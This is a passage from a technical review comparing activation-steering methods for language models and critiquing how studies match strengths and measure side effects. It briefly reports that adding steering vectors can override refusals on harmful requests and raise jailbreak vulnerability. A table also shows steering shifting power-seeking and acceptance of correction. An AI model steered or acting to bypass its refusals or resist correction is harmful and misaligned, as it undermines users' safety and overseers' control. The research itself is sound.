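| Answering harmful requests | Gemma 2 2B | 5.96 | Not reported | 0.00 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.72 | 6.50 | 0.87 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.40 | 4.48 | 0.16 |
| Less hallucination | Gemma 2 2B | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Less bias | Gemma 2 2B | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 |
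| | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.08 | 5.46 | 4.14 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.09 | 6.76 | −0.05 |

ACE did better than ablation on harmful requests and worse on bias in every model with results for both. Neither was consistently better on hallucination. Siu and colleagues applied ablation throughout the model but ACE at a single layer, so we can't tell from the table what ACE's added constant contributes.

CAA's results on harmful requests are suspiciously poor, so ACE's large lead over it is weaker evidence against addition than it appears. Abdullaev and colleagues overrode refusals on 91 percent of prompts in the same Qwen model by adding a mean-difference vector. Siu and colleagues computed CAA's direction from multiple-choice questions and edited only the tokens after the instruction, whereas for ACE they used ordinary prompts and edited every token. Those differences probably account for much of the gap.

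If damage grows faster than the target effect as strength rises, a weaker setting gets a better ratio, so the ratio doesn't fairly compare methods whose target effects differ in size. Entanglement also counts any change as damage, even an improvement. But the separate measurements do reveal side effects that ordinary benchmarks would miss. Social behaviors and normative judgment, which covers morality and political views, changed most whichever target the researchers chose, while average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2 percent.

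### Side effects across 23 methods

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of side effects, using a test suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning. The target effect was again how clearly a concept appeared in answers to unrelated requests, scored from 0 to 2. For each of 500 concepts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of training answers, with and without the concept. Most methods with an adjustable strength had 14 settings.

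Eleven measures covered the side effects:

- relevance and fluency, as rated by GPT-4o-mini
- MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH and IFEval (following precise instructions)
- TruthfulQA and two measures of social bias
- how often jailbreak prompts succeeded and how often the model refused harmless requests

For each measure, Yang and colleagues divided the loss by the width of the scale, then averaged the results:

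loss = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

composite side effect = (loss₁ + … + loss₁₁) / 11

They reversed the sign for measures where lower is better. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven scores got worse by an average of 10 percent of their range. This average can hide a serious problem in one area. If fluency fell by 0.26 on its 0-to-2 scale and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.01.

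In both models, whenever an activation method achieved a higher target effect than prompting, it also had a larger composite side effect. The comparison included every strength setting for the activation methods, so it is much closer to a matched-effect comparison than testing each method once would be, although prompting had only one setting. Yang and colleagues see adjustable strength as activation steering's remaining advantage, since it can push the target effect higher than their prompts did.

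The table shows results for a subset of 50 concepts with English requests. Each method uses the strength that gave it the best overall score under AxBench's formula. Changes are relative to the unsteered model, on a 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
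| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Mean-difference addition | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| HiDRA | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

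The prompt written for each concept beat mean-difference addition in every column, so the two can be compared without matching them on effect. In the smaller model, the prompt produced three times the concept gain with about a twentieth of the fluency loss. However, the results depend on the prompt's wording. The fixed template told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense, and in the larger model this produced the highest concept gain in the table but also a large loss of relevance.

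#### Training helps when it uses the model's output

A-PSR was the strongest rival to prompting. It is designed to imitate the effect of a prompt, and it adds a learned direction at every layer, with a gate that adjusts the strength for each token. It beat prompting on AxBench's overall score in both models. In the smaller model, A-PSR improved on the unsteered score by 0.95 points and prompting by 0.84. In the larger model, the gains were 1.18 and 1.03.

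But A-PSR's composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, and most of that damage was of kinds that AxBench doesn't measure. If the losses in the table are typical of all 500 concepts, relevance and fluency account for about a quarter of the composite in the 2B model and about a tenth in the 9B model, and the nine other measures account for the rest. A researcher who used only AxBench would have concluded that activation steering had overtaken prompting.

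Yang and colleagues found that learned edits generally had better trade-offs than edits that need no optimization, such as mean-difference addition. But a linear classifier's direction and ODESteer, which moves activations along the gradient of a trained classifier, had smaller concept gains than the mean difference in both models. These two methods are trained to separate activations, whereas most of the successful methods learned from the text the model should produce or from the effect of a prompt.

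Among the methods without such training, the mean difference did best. It raised the overall score by 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.35 in the larger one. The next best were a principal component at 0.08 and HiDRA at 0.12. HiDRA, AUSteer and Spherical Steering, all from 2026, aim to steer better without gradient training by using more elaborate edits. None of them beat simple addition here, and AUSteer's concept gain was slightly below zero in both models.

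The mean difference also keeps much of its full effect when trained on only a few examples, but that doesn't make it the best choice when data are scarce. With 24 labeled examples per concept, it raised the overall score by 0.03 in the 2B model and 0.21 in the 9B model, while A-PSR raised it by 0.63 and 0.91. Prompting is another option, since it needs no examples.

#### How rotation did

Spherical Steering, the only rotation method in the comparison, hardly worked. In the 2B model it lost almost as much fluency as mean-difference addition but gained only about a quarter as much concept expression. In the 9B model it gained slightly less concept expression than the random direction. It raised the overall score by 0.05 and 0.02 in the two models, so Yang and colleagues leave it out of their main cross-language table, which drops methods that raise the score by less than 0.1. They plot its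 full strength sweep in the appendix.

A poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain this, because they tried 14 strengths from 0.04 to 1 and kept the best. The gate is a more likely cause. They fixed its sharpness at 20 and its threshold at 0.1 for every concept, so the method edits an activation only if its cosine with the target direction is below about −0.005. This may suit truthfulness, where some answers need no correction, but here the unsteered model almost never mentions the concept. Many activations could have a slightly positive cosine for unrelated reasons, and the method would not edit them at any strength.

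You et al. also got much better results in one model by rotating at three layers instead of one, whereas Yang et al. rotated only at layer 20. Yang et al. applied mean-difference addition only at that layer too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The result is evidence against using Spherical Steering with these settings to insert a concept, but it is weak evidence about rotation in general.

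#### Other languages

Simple addition did worse when the requests weren't in English. Yang and colleagues tested Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with the same vectors and strengths. In the 2B model, the mean difference produced the same concept gain as in English, 0.31, but the fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58 and the relevance loss from 0.27 to 0.61. Prompting's fluency loss stayed below 0.02, and its relevance loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

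Of the 13 methods in the main table that worked in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and nine lost more fluency when tested in the 2B model. A strength that looks safe in English may therefore be too high in other languages, and Yoo and colleagues suspected the same of the thresholds for capping. In the 9B model, mean-difference addition kept 88 percent of its overall gain in the other languages, compared with 46 percent in the 2B model.

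### How far the ranking depends on the measures

Giving eleven measures equal weight is arbitrary, because a company running a math tutor, for example, may care much more about wrong answers than about a slight increase in refusals. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and recalculated the composite side effect for each. They counted how often prompting was "undominated", meaning that no other method at any strength had both a higher target effect and a lower composite side effect.

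| Type of weights | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The case for prompting is therefore strong for developers who care about a broad range of side effects. It is weaker for those who care about only one or two, because some activation methods did better than prompting on particular capabilities. Being undominated also doesn't by itself make prompting the best choice, since a method with a higher target effect and more side effects can be undominated too. The choice between them then depends on how much a developer values the extra effect.

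Which methods did least damage often depended on the measure. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each measure and found mixed agreement between the rankings in the 2B model and generally stronger agreement in the 9B model. They suggest that the smaller model fails many of the harder questions even without steering, so damage is harder to see. Refusal of harmless requests was the main exception in both models, because its rankings were unrelated or even opposed to most of the others.

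A method that barely reduces fluency may still score badly on another measure. Safety measures are especially hard to interpret when the output is incoherent, because classifiers can disagree about whether such text is harmful, as Dang and Ngo found.

In the 2B model, weak positive steering with some methods raised accuracy on MMLU, which is unrelated to the steered concepts. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concept directions overlap with directions the model uses for other tasks. If so, some side effects depend on what the vector represents, and applying the vector differently wouldn't remove them.

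### Where the broad tests stop

Yang and colleagues list Angular Steering and Selective Steering in their catalog of methods but didn't test them, and they also didn't test Linear-AcT, MiMiC or capping. Apart from one version of rotation, the poor results for newer edits therefore come from other methods, and they are only indirect evidence against transport and capping.

The task also suits prompting unusually well. A developer can easily get a chat model to mention baseball by telling it to. Instructions are less likely to make a model truthful, or to keep it in character as an assistant while a user tries to talk it out of that role. Researchers developed rotation and capping for problems of this kind.

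Both models are small Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini rated answers of at most 128 tokens, too short to reveal the kind of endless output that Raj saw, although MATH and IFEval allowed 1,024 tokens. Yang and colleagues varied each method's strength but mostly kept its other settings fixed. That is a reasonable way to compare 23 methods, but it favors edits with few settings, such as mean-difference addition.

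## Whether published comparisons measure the same thing

Papers can report very different results for the same method, even on the same model and benchmark. You et al. tested the base Llama 3.1 8B model on TruthfulQA and found that CAA, which adds a steering vector, raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by only about 3 points. Spherical Steering, which rotates activations instead, scored 15 points higher than CAA. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports the same comparison, but with CAA raising the score by 18 points, from 43.0 to 61.0, and Spherical Steering reaching 63.5, only 2.5 points higher than CAA.

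The two groups calculated the combined score slightly differently and got different unsteered scores, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. But these differences seem unlikely to explain why CAA gained 3 points in one study and 18 in the other. The strength and layer of the edit are more likely causes. When a paper reports that a new method beat addition, the reason could be a better edit or just a different test.

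### Three ways to set the strength

The simplest way to compare methods is to run each one at its default setting, usually the one its inventors recommended. This takes little compute, but a default that suits one model or task may be much too weak or too strong for another. Researchers can instead sweep many strengths and report each method's best score. This is fairer if the sweeps are equally thorough, but the best scores may come with very different side effects. A matched-effect comparison avoids that problem by holding the target effect equal across methods.

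Suppose method A produces the intended behavior in 60 percent of answers and raises perplexity by 5 percent, while method B produces it in 80 percent of answers and raises perplexity by 15 percent. These results don't show which method does less damage for the same amount of steering, because B also steers more. To find out, we would have to reduce B's strength until it also produced the behavior in 60 percent of answers, then measure perplexity again.

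Which method does less damage at 60 percent depends on how B behaves at lower strengths, which the original two results don't show. In theory, damage from a small edit grows roughly with the square of its strength. If B's target effect is proportional to its strength, reaching 60 percent takes three-quarters of the original strength and raises perplexity by about 8 percent, so A does less damage. But if B's effect had almost leveled off by 80 percent, half the strength might be enough. Perplexity would then rise by about 4 percent, and B would do less damage.

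### One setting per method

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared CAA, ITI and Linear-AcT with prompting and LoRA fine-tuning. Four of the six authors had helped develop Linear-AcT, so they had no obvious reason to favor CAA or ITI.

They tried to make models write about 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots, golf and the color blue. They tested two versions each of three Qwen3 models and one SmolLM3 model, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base version was trained only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version was then trained to answer requests. For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of generic prompts such as "Tell a story". A larger model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and instruction following.

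The authors also rated 1,200 of the continuations without knowing which method had produced them. Their agreement with the judge, measured by linear kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.78 for concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. Agreement on instruction following was low mainly because the judge accepted answers that merely elaborated on the prompt, such as a definition of "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief".

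In the base models, edits that successfully introduced the concept also made the output much less fluent and relevant, partly because it became repetitive. Linear-AcT made SmolLM3 repeatedly write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the three edits, CAA had the best balance between effect and fluency, but prompting and fine-tuning did better than all three on both.

In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised concept ratings, and most outputs looked no different. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are much harder to steer, but the edits may have been too weak or in the wrong place. They report only one setting for each edit, although they themselves recommend a sweep for ITI and Linear-AcT. Panickssery and colleagues steered chat versions of Llama 2 with CAA, and Yang and colleagues got modest concept gains from addition in instruction-tuned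 Gemma models.

These models also stayed very fluent, but the edits hardly changed their output, so their fluency is little evidence that the edits are gentle. CAA struck a good balance in the base models, but with only one setting per method, we can't tell whether CAA is a gentler edit or just ran at a better strength.

The ranking reversed when the aim was to remove toxicity. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, all three edits reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. The detoxifying instructions were simple, such as asking for a positive or harmless continuation, and more elaborate ones might have worked better. Still, prompting's advantage at inserting concepts may not extend to removing unwanted behavior.

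### When one method gets a better search

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* introduces COBRAS, which moves an activation in small steps toward examples of desired behavior and away from examples of undesired behavior, while keeping the activation's length fixed. The paper compares COBRAS with seven other methods on truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity.

Baselines with a comparable strength setting got only a few values, most of them from an earlier paper:

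| Model | Strengths tried for these baselines |
|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1, and 20 to 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 1, and 3 to 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1, and 4 to 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1, and 13 to 16 |

The researchers reported the best result for each baseline and used published settings for the remaining methods. For COBRAS, they swept the corresponding setting from 0.1 to 1.0 on TruthfulQA and the helpfulness benchmark, and chose a value for each model. They therefore tuned COBRAS more thoroughly than the other methods, and did so on benchmarks that also supplied two of the three main results used to rank them.

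The toxicity results for Falcon closely resemble the hypothetical example. CAA lowered the average toxicity score from 0.255 to 0.076 but raised the perplexity of the output from 15.4 to 75.6. COBRAS lowered toxicity only to 0.138 and left perplexity almost unchanged at 15.3. If CAA's result came from a strength of 20 or more, the natural next step would be to test a strength between 1 and 20. A weaker CAA edit might match COBRAS on toxicity with little damage, or it might still do more damage than COBRAS, but these results don't show which.

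Linear-AcT did surprisingly badly in the same tests, lowering the toxicity score by less than 0.02 in all four models. In its developers' tests, it had cut the share of toxic continuations to less than a quarter. The two groups used different prompts and toxicity measures, but the contrast suggests that Linear-AcT was not working as intended here.

#### Giving every method the same gate

The comparison of side effects was also uneven, because COBRAS had a gate that the baselines lacked. The gate weakens the steering or switches it off when a prompt's activation is too far from the examples used to fit the edit.

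The researchers added a simpler gate to COBRAS and three other methods in Llama 3.1 8B to see how much a gate helps. They fitted every method to TruthfulQA and measured side effects on grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

| Edit | TruthfulQA score, no gate | Math accuracy, no gate (%) | TruthfulQA score, same gate | Math accuracy, same gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 48.7 | n/a | n/a |
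| CAA | 61.0 | 15.8 | 58.6 | 48.9 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 58.2 | 49.5 |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 47.3 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 63.6 | 47.7 |

Without a gate, every method seriously damaged the model's math ability. CAA and Spherical Steering had fairly similar TruthfulQA scores, but the model solved 16 percent of problems with CAA and only 1 percent with Spherical Steering. With the same gate, all four methods kept math accuracy close to its unsteered level. COBRAS still had the highest TruthfulQA score, but the gate explains nearly all of its success at preserving math ability.

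COBRAS's score of 68.1 on TruthfulQA therefore comes from a version that used a simpler gate and could hardly do math. With its own gate, COBRAS scored 64.8 on TruthfulQA and 48.6 percent on math.

Even the good math results are little evidence of whether the edit itself damages output, because the gate preserved accuracy mostly by switching steering off. At one setting in Llama, it left an average of 7 percent of the steering strength on math problems and almost none on MMLU questions. The researchers acknowledge that the gate may have reacted partly to format, since the math and MMLU prompts were formatted differently from the TruthfulQA prompts.

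Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, is a better test because its prompts used the same instruction as TruthfulQA's. The gate kept about half the steering strength on these questions, and accuracy fell only from 67.1 to 65.6 percent.

#### A matched comparison inside the paper

One of the COBRAS experiments comes close to a matched-effect comparison. The method steers activations less if they already point toward the desired behavior. When the researchers removed this adjustment, the share of informative answers fell from 88 to 52 percent. But removing it also made the edits larger on average, which could have caused some of the drop.

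They scaled the whole edit down until its average step was the same size as before. Truthfulness was then 75.5 percent, almost the same as the full method's 74.8 percent, and 74 percent of answers were informative. In this matched comparison, the feature preserved 14 percentage points of informativeness, which is substantial but less than half of the 36-point benefit in the unmatched comparison.

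#### A baseline that barely moves

The baseline in *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks suspicious. The researchers argue that activations lie on curved surfaces, so pushing them in a straight line can move them away from anything the model normally produces. Their method converts an activation into about 20 curved coordinates, adds a mean difference there and converts the result back. It then restores the part of the activation that the coordinates left out.

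They compared this method with ordinary mean-difference addition in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the change in the probability of the target answer. For written answers, a judge model rated the target trait from 0 to 100. They varied the steering strength and calculated the scores from the resulting curves.

| Target | Phi: addition | Phi: Curveball | Llama: addition | Llama: Curveball |
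|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple choice (percentage points)** | | | | |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| **Written answers (judge points)** | | | | |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
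| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

On multiple-choice questions in Phi, addition never changed the probability of the target answer by more than 3 percentage points, but it changed the same model's written answers by 61 to 90 points. Addition may be ineffective on those four behaviors, or the sweep may have stopped before addition was strong enough to have an effect.

Using the same range of strengths for both methods wouldn't necessarily make the sweep fair. Both multiply a vector of length 1 by the strength, but that length is defined in curved coordinates for Curveball and in the original activation space for addition. A strength of 10 can be a large edit with one method and a tiny one with the other. The same problem affects Raval and colleagues' simulations with artificial data, which compare the methods at equal strength settings. Curveball got about as close to the target as addition,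 or closer, in 73 percent of those conditions.

In Llama's written answers, addition did better than Curveball on three of the four traits, by a particularly large margin on rudeness. The table reports only the target effect, so even where Curveball clearly did better, the scores don't show whether it damaged the output less.

#### Choosing the highest score

A baseline can be at a disadvantage even after a thorough sweep of its settings. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which proposes another steering method, describes trying a range of angles for Angular Steering and keeping the one with the highest steering score. If such a score ignores fluency, the selected angle may damage the output more than necessary, because a somewhat smaller angle might steer almost as strongly with much less damage.

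The best score in a sweep can also overstate performance, as with the sweep over the number of clusters in CHaRS. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports the best results from a shared grid of layers and strengths, but cautions that they may be better than a developer would get from one setting chosen in advance.

### Setting a limit on damage

Some researchers compare methods by the strongest effect each achieves within a limit on side effects. In its tests of personality and emotion, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* counts only steering strengths at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both exceed 85 out of 100. Rodríguez and colleagues earlier used a similar rule for toxicity, based on Wikipedia perplexity. Such limits prevent a method from ranking first by producing gibberish, but the result depends on where researchers set them. In the personality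 and emotion tests, no method averaged above 95 on both measures, so a limit slightly above 95 would have ruled out all of them.

Methods that meet the same limit can also have different side effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tests each method at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and keeps the strength that gives the most control while preserving at least 80 percent of the model's original capability score. Because these strengths are so far apart, one method may score just above 80 percent while another stays near 100 percent, since the next strength up would take it below the limit. The control measured for each method would then depend on the spacing of the strengths as well as the quality of the method.

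To test how long steering should last, that study used the same additive vector at the same layer of OLMo 3 7B and varied only the number of tokens edited. Steering only the beginning of a response kept most of the control over behavior and preserved capability better than steering the whole response. In one example, editing only the last token of the prompt made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. A new method that edits fewer tokens than its baseline could therefore do less damage even if it has no other advantage.

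### Matching the effect or the damage

In a matched-effect comparison, researchers measure how the target effect changes with steering strength, then find the strength at which it equals the effect of the competing method. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) uses this approach to test whether steering can put simulated study participants into the same emotional state as a written prompt does.

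For gratitude, steering matched the prompt's effect at a strength of about 2.7, with a 95 percent interval of 2.5 to 2.8. For a feeling of lacking control, even the lowest strength tested had a larger effect than the prompt, so no tested strength matched it, though a lower one might have.

The match also depended on what the researchers measured. At a strength they called "moderate", which was below 2.7, steering had a smaller effect than the prompt on the main check for increased gratitude but a larger effect on a related measure, elevation. A strength that matches the prompt on one measure may therefore overshoot it on another, so a comparison of side effects could depend on which measure the researchers use for matching.

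The opposite approach is to match side effects and compare the target effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares rotation with addition this way. The researchers set an acceptable level of side effects for addition, then varied the angle of a gated rotation, similar to Spherical Steering, until its side effects reached the same level.

In tests on sentiment, the gate stayed mostly closed for Llama and Qwen, and even the largest rotation couldn't reach the chosen level of side effect for any direction in Qwen or for a range of directions in Llama. The researchers left those comparisons undefined and did not test rotation without the gate. These results strengthen the suspicion that Spherical Steering did so little in Yang and colleagues' tests because its gate rarely opened.

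Raj tested whether CAA's direction matters or whether any disturbance of the same size would do. In each of 109 settings, he compared CAA with other directions scaled to cause the same disruption, measured by the change in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. He matched the disruption in 95 percent of attempts. The average change in the intended direction was 0.124 with CAA and close to zero with the other directions.

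Raj compared directions rather than kinds of edit, but researchers could use the same procedure to compare rotation with addition. This procedure is more informative than matching edits by length, because edits of the same length can disrupt a model much more in some directions than in others.

### What counts as damage

Even a carefully matched comparison can mislead if its measure of side effects is poor. Macocco and colleagues tested how well several measures that take little compute agreed with the judge's fluency ratings, using the average result for each of 48 combinations of model and method. They calculated Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the combinations in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.

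The perplexity of the generated text had a correlation of 0 with its fluency. For example, a passage that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.3. Fine-tuned models also tended to write in a more ornate style, which raised perplexity without making the text less fluent.

The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. It worked well partly because the edits in this study usually failed by repeating the concept. Macocco and colleagues warn that it may miss subtler damage from future methods. The ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it should only be used to compare texts of similar length.

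These findings make the low output perplexities in some steering papers weaker evidence that the output was undamaged. They apply less directly to perplexity on fixed reference text, such as Wikipedia, because a model can't lower that score by repeating itself. A high output perplexity can still suggest damage when other measures agree. In the Falcon toxicity test, CAA also lowered the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.95 to 0.85, so some of the damage was probably real.

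Perplexity, word diversity and MMLU can all miss output that is fluent but false, such as the steered summary that turned criticism of Finnair into praise. To catch such errors in a summary, someone has to compare it with the original article.

A comparison that tests only general knowledge and plainly worded harmful requests can also miss a loss of safety. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) separates three kinds of specificity, meaning how well an edit leaves other behavior unchanged. General specificity covers unrelated abilities, control specificity covers behavior close to the target, and robustness specificity covers whether that behavior withstands adversarial prompts. *STR* (2026), a paper on reducing steering's side effects, reports that Goyal and Daumé III found steering could preserve general abilities and ordinary refusals while making models more vulnerable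 to adversarial prompts.

Stricter tests can lower estimates of the target effect too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes work from 2024 that evaluated CAA more rigorously and found it less effective than previous papers had reported. The choice of test also affects whether methods are matched on target effect, since two methods with equal effects on multiple-choice questions can differ in their effects on written answers.

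### What a fair comparison needs

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends measuring the target behavior across a range of intervention strengths, along with any loss of general capability and any unintended change in other behavior. Existing studies differ widely in how they choose strengths and what they hold equal when comparing methods.

| Study | How the researchers chose strengths | What they kept equal |
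|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues | One setting per edit | Models, concepts and generic prompts |
| *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* | A few values or published settings for baselines, and a finer sweep for the new method | Benchmarks, and the gate in one experiment |
| Raval and colleagues | A sweep | Models, layers and behaviors |
| *Where Steering Signals Come From* | Best score in a grid | The grid of layers and strengths |
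| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Largest effect within a quality limit | Minimum fluency and adherence |
| *One Token Can Be Enough* | Most control within a capability limit | Vector, layer and minimum capability |
| Yang and colleagues | Full sweeps for most methods | Concepts, requests and side-effect measures |
| *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* | The strength at which steering equals a prompt | Target effect on one measure |
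| *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* | The angle at which rotation reaches addition's side effect | Side effects |
| Raj | Other directions scaled to match CAA | Size of the edit or disruption of unrelated text |

A fair test of rotation against addition would fit both to the same examples, apply them to the same layers and tokens, and use a gate with both or with neither. The researchers would search over strengths equally thoroughly for each method, testing values close enough together to show how its effect grows, and would choose all other settings on questions not used for the final scores.

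Researchers should compare side effects at several levels of target effect, since one edit may do less damage for small changes in behavior and another for large ones. They should measure errors in long written answers and resistance to adversarial prompts, as well as perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy. If one method can't reach the other's target effect at any strength, they should report that separately, because there is no matched setting at which to compare the damage.

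## Whether keeping activation length fixed protects fluency

Most published comparisons of rotation and addition change several things at once, such as the layers, the gate and the search for a good strength. Aparin and Gaintseva tested length more directly by turning activations to the same direction with and without the extra length that addition brings. Length made little difference at weak strengths, and at strong ones the fixed-length version damaged the output far more. This result goes against supporters of rotation, who argue that added length harms the output.

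### Separating length from direction

Let s be the concept direction, scaled to length 1. An activation's alignment c is the cosine of its angle with s, so it is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If q is the unit direction of whatever remains after removing the component along s, then

h = |h| · (c s + √(1 − c²) q)

Steering raises the alignment to a target γ. Addition and rotation can reach the same direction, γs + √(1 − γ²)q, in which case the resulting activations differ only in length.

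Suppose an activation has length 10 and alignment 0.1. Its component along the concept direction s is 1, and the rest of the vector has length 9.95. To raise the alignment to 0.7, addition adds 8.75 along s, which leaves the rest at 9.95 and lengthens the activation to 13.9. Rotation keeps the length at 10, so raising the concept component to 7 shrinks the rest to 7.1.

| Target alignment | Length after addition | Rest after addition | Rest after rotation | Distance moved by addition | Distance moved by rotation |
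|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 9.95 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 9.95 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.7 | 13.9 | 9.95 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 6.6 |

At an alignment of 0.3, the two edits are nearly the same. At 0.7, rotation moves the activation a shorter distance but removes more of the information it encoded besides the concept.

### Six edits matched on alignment

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits, which differ in whether they keep the activation's original length and whether they bring every token to the same alignment.

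| Edit | New activation | Keeps length | Same alignment for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (CAA) | h + αs | No | No |
| Renormalized addition | h + αs, rescaled to length \|h\| | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with a separate α for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a set alignment | \|h\| (γs + √(1 − γ²) q) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a set angle | h turned toward s by the same angle for every token | Yes | No |
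| Scaled rotation | β \|h\| (γs + √(1 − γ²) q) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

For matched addition, they calculated each token's strength as

α = |h| · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

With the example's numbers, this gives 8.75. They tested target alignments of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Three of the edits can't set each token's alignment, so for those they searched for the strength that brought the average alignment to the target.

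The paper calls rotation to a set alignment "Spherical Steering". Unlike the method of You et al., this version has no gate and rotates every token to the same alignment.

The experiments covered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The four datasets were TruthfulQA, two collections of movie reviews for steering sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB), and CivilComments for steering away from toxicity. For each model and dataset, the researchers computed a mean-difference direction from 256 pairs of examples and used it for all six edits. They steered at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the model. They measured damage by the perplexity ratio on Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

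### Does length carry the concept?

Supporters of rotation assume that an activation's direction carries the concept and its length doesn't. To check this, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the raw activation, from its direction alone, and from its length alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the direction-only classifier's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the raw-activation classifier's. The length-only classifiers scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, even in Gemma, where lengths vary widely.

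These results suggest that a steering method can change the concept without changing length, but they don't show that changing length is harmful, so they support only half of the case for rotation. A yes-or-no classifier also can't test Pham and Nguyen's suggestion that length reflects how intense a meaning is.

### The same direction at different lengths

When matched addition and rotation bring an activation to the same alignment, they give it the same direction, so comparing them isolates the effect of length. At low alignments, the two edits had similar effects on the target behavior, perplexity and MMLU. At high alignments, rotation raised perplexity far more and usually lost more MMLU accuracy. Their effects on the target behavior were still similar on average, though they varied more between models and datasets. Rotation's extra damage therefore doesn't seem to come from stronger steering.

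Ordinary addition and renormalized addition also differ only in length, but restoring the original length made little difference to perplexity or the target behavior. The paper doesn't explain why length matters so much more in the other pair. Perhaps a fixed push does less damage at the same average alignment because it leaves some tokens well below that average. Length may matter mainly when the edit has already damaged the model badly.

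Keeping activation length fixed didn't guarantee stability either. Rotation by a set angle and renormalized addition both preserve length exactly, but at high alignments the rotation raised perplexity much more. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to differences in how far each edit turns each token's activation.

The first token of a prompt may be part of the reason. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation can be far longer than those of other tokens. If it were 50 times as long, adding a vector that turned an ordinary activation by 39 degrees would turn the first token's by only about 1 degree, whereas a fixed-angle rotation would turn both by 39. Attention components often rely heavily on the first token, so turning its activation that far could disrupt the whole passage. The researchers could have tested this by leaving the first token unedited, but they didn't.

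### How much length matters at useful strengths

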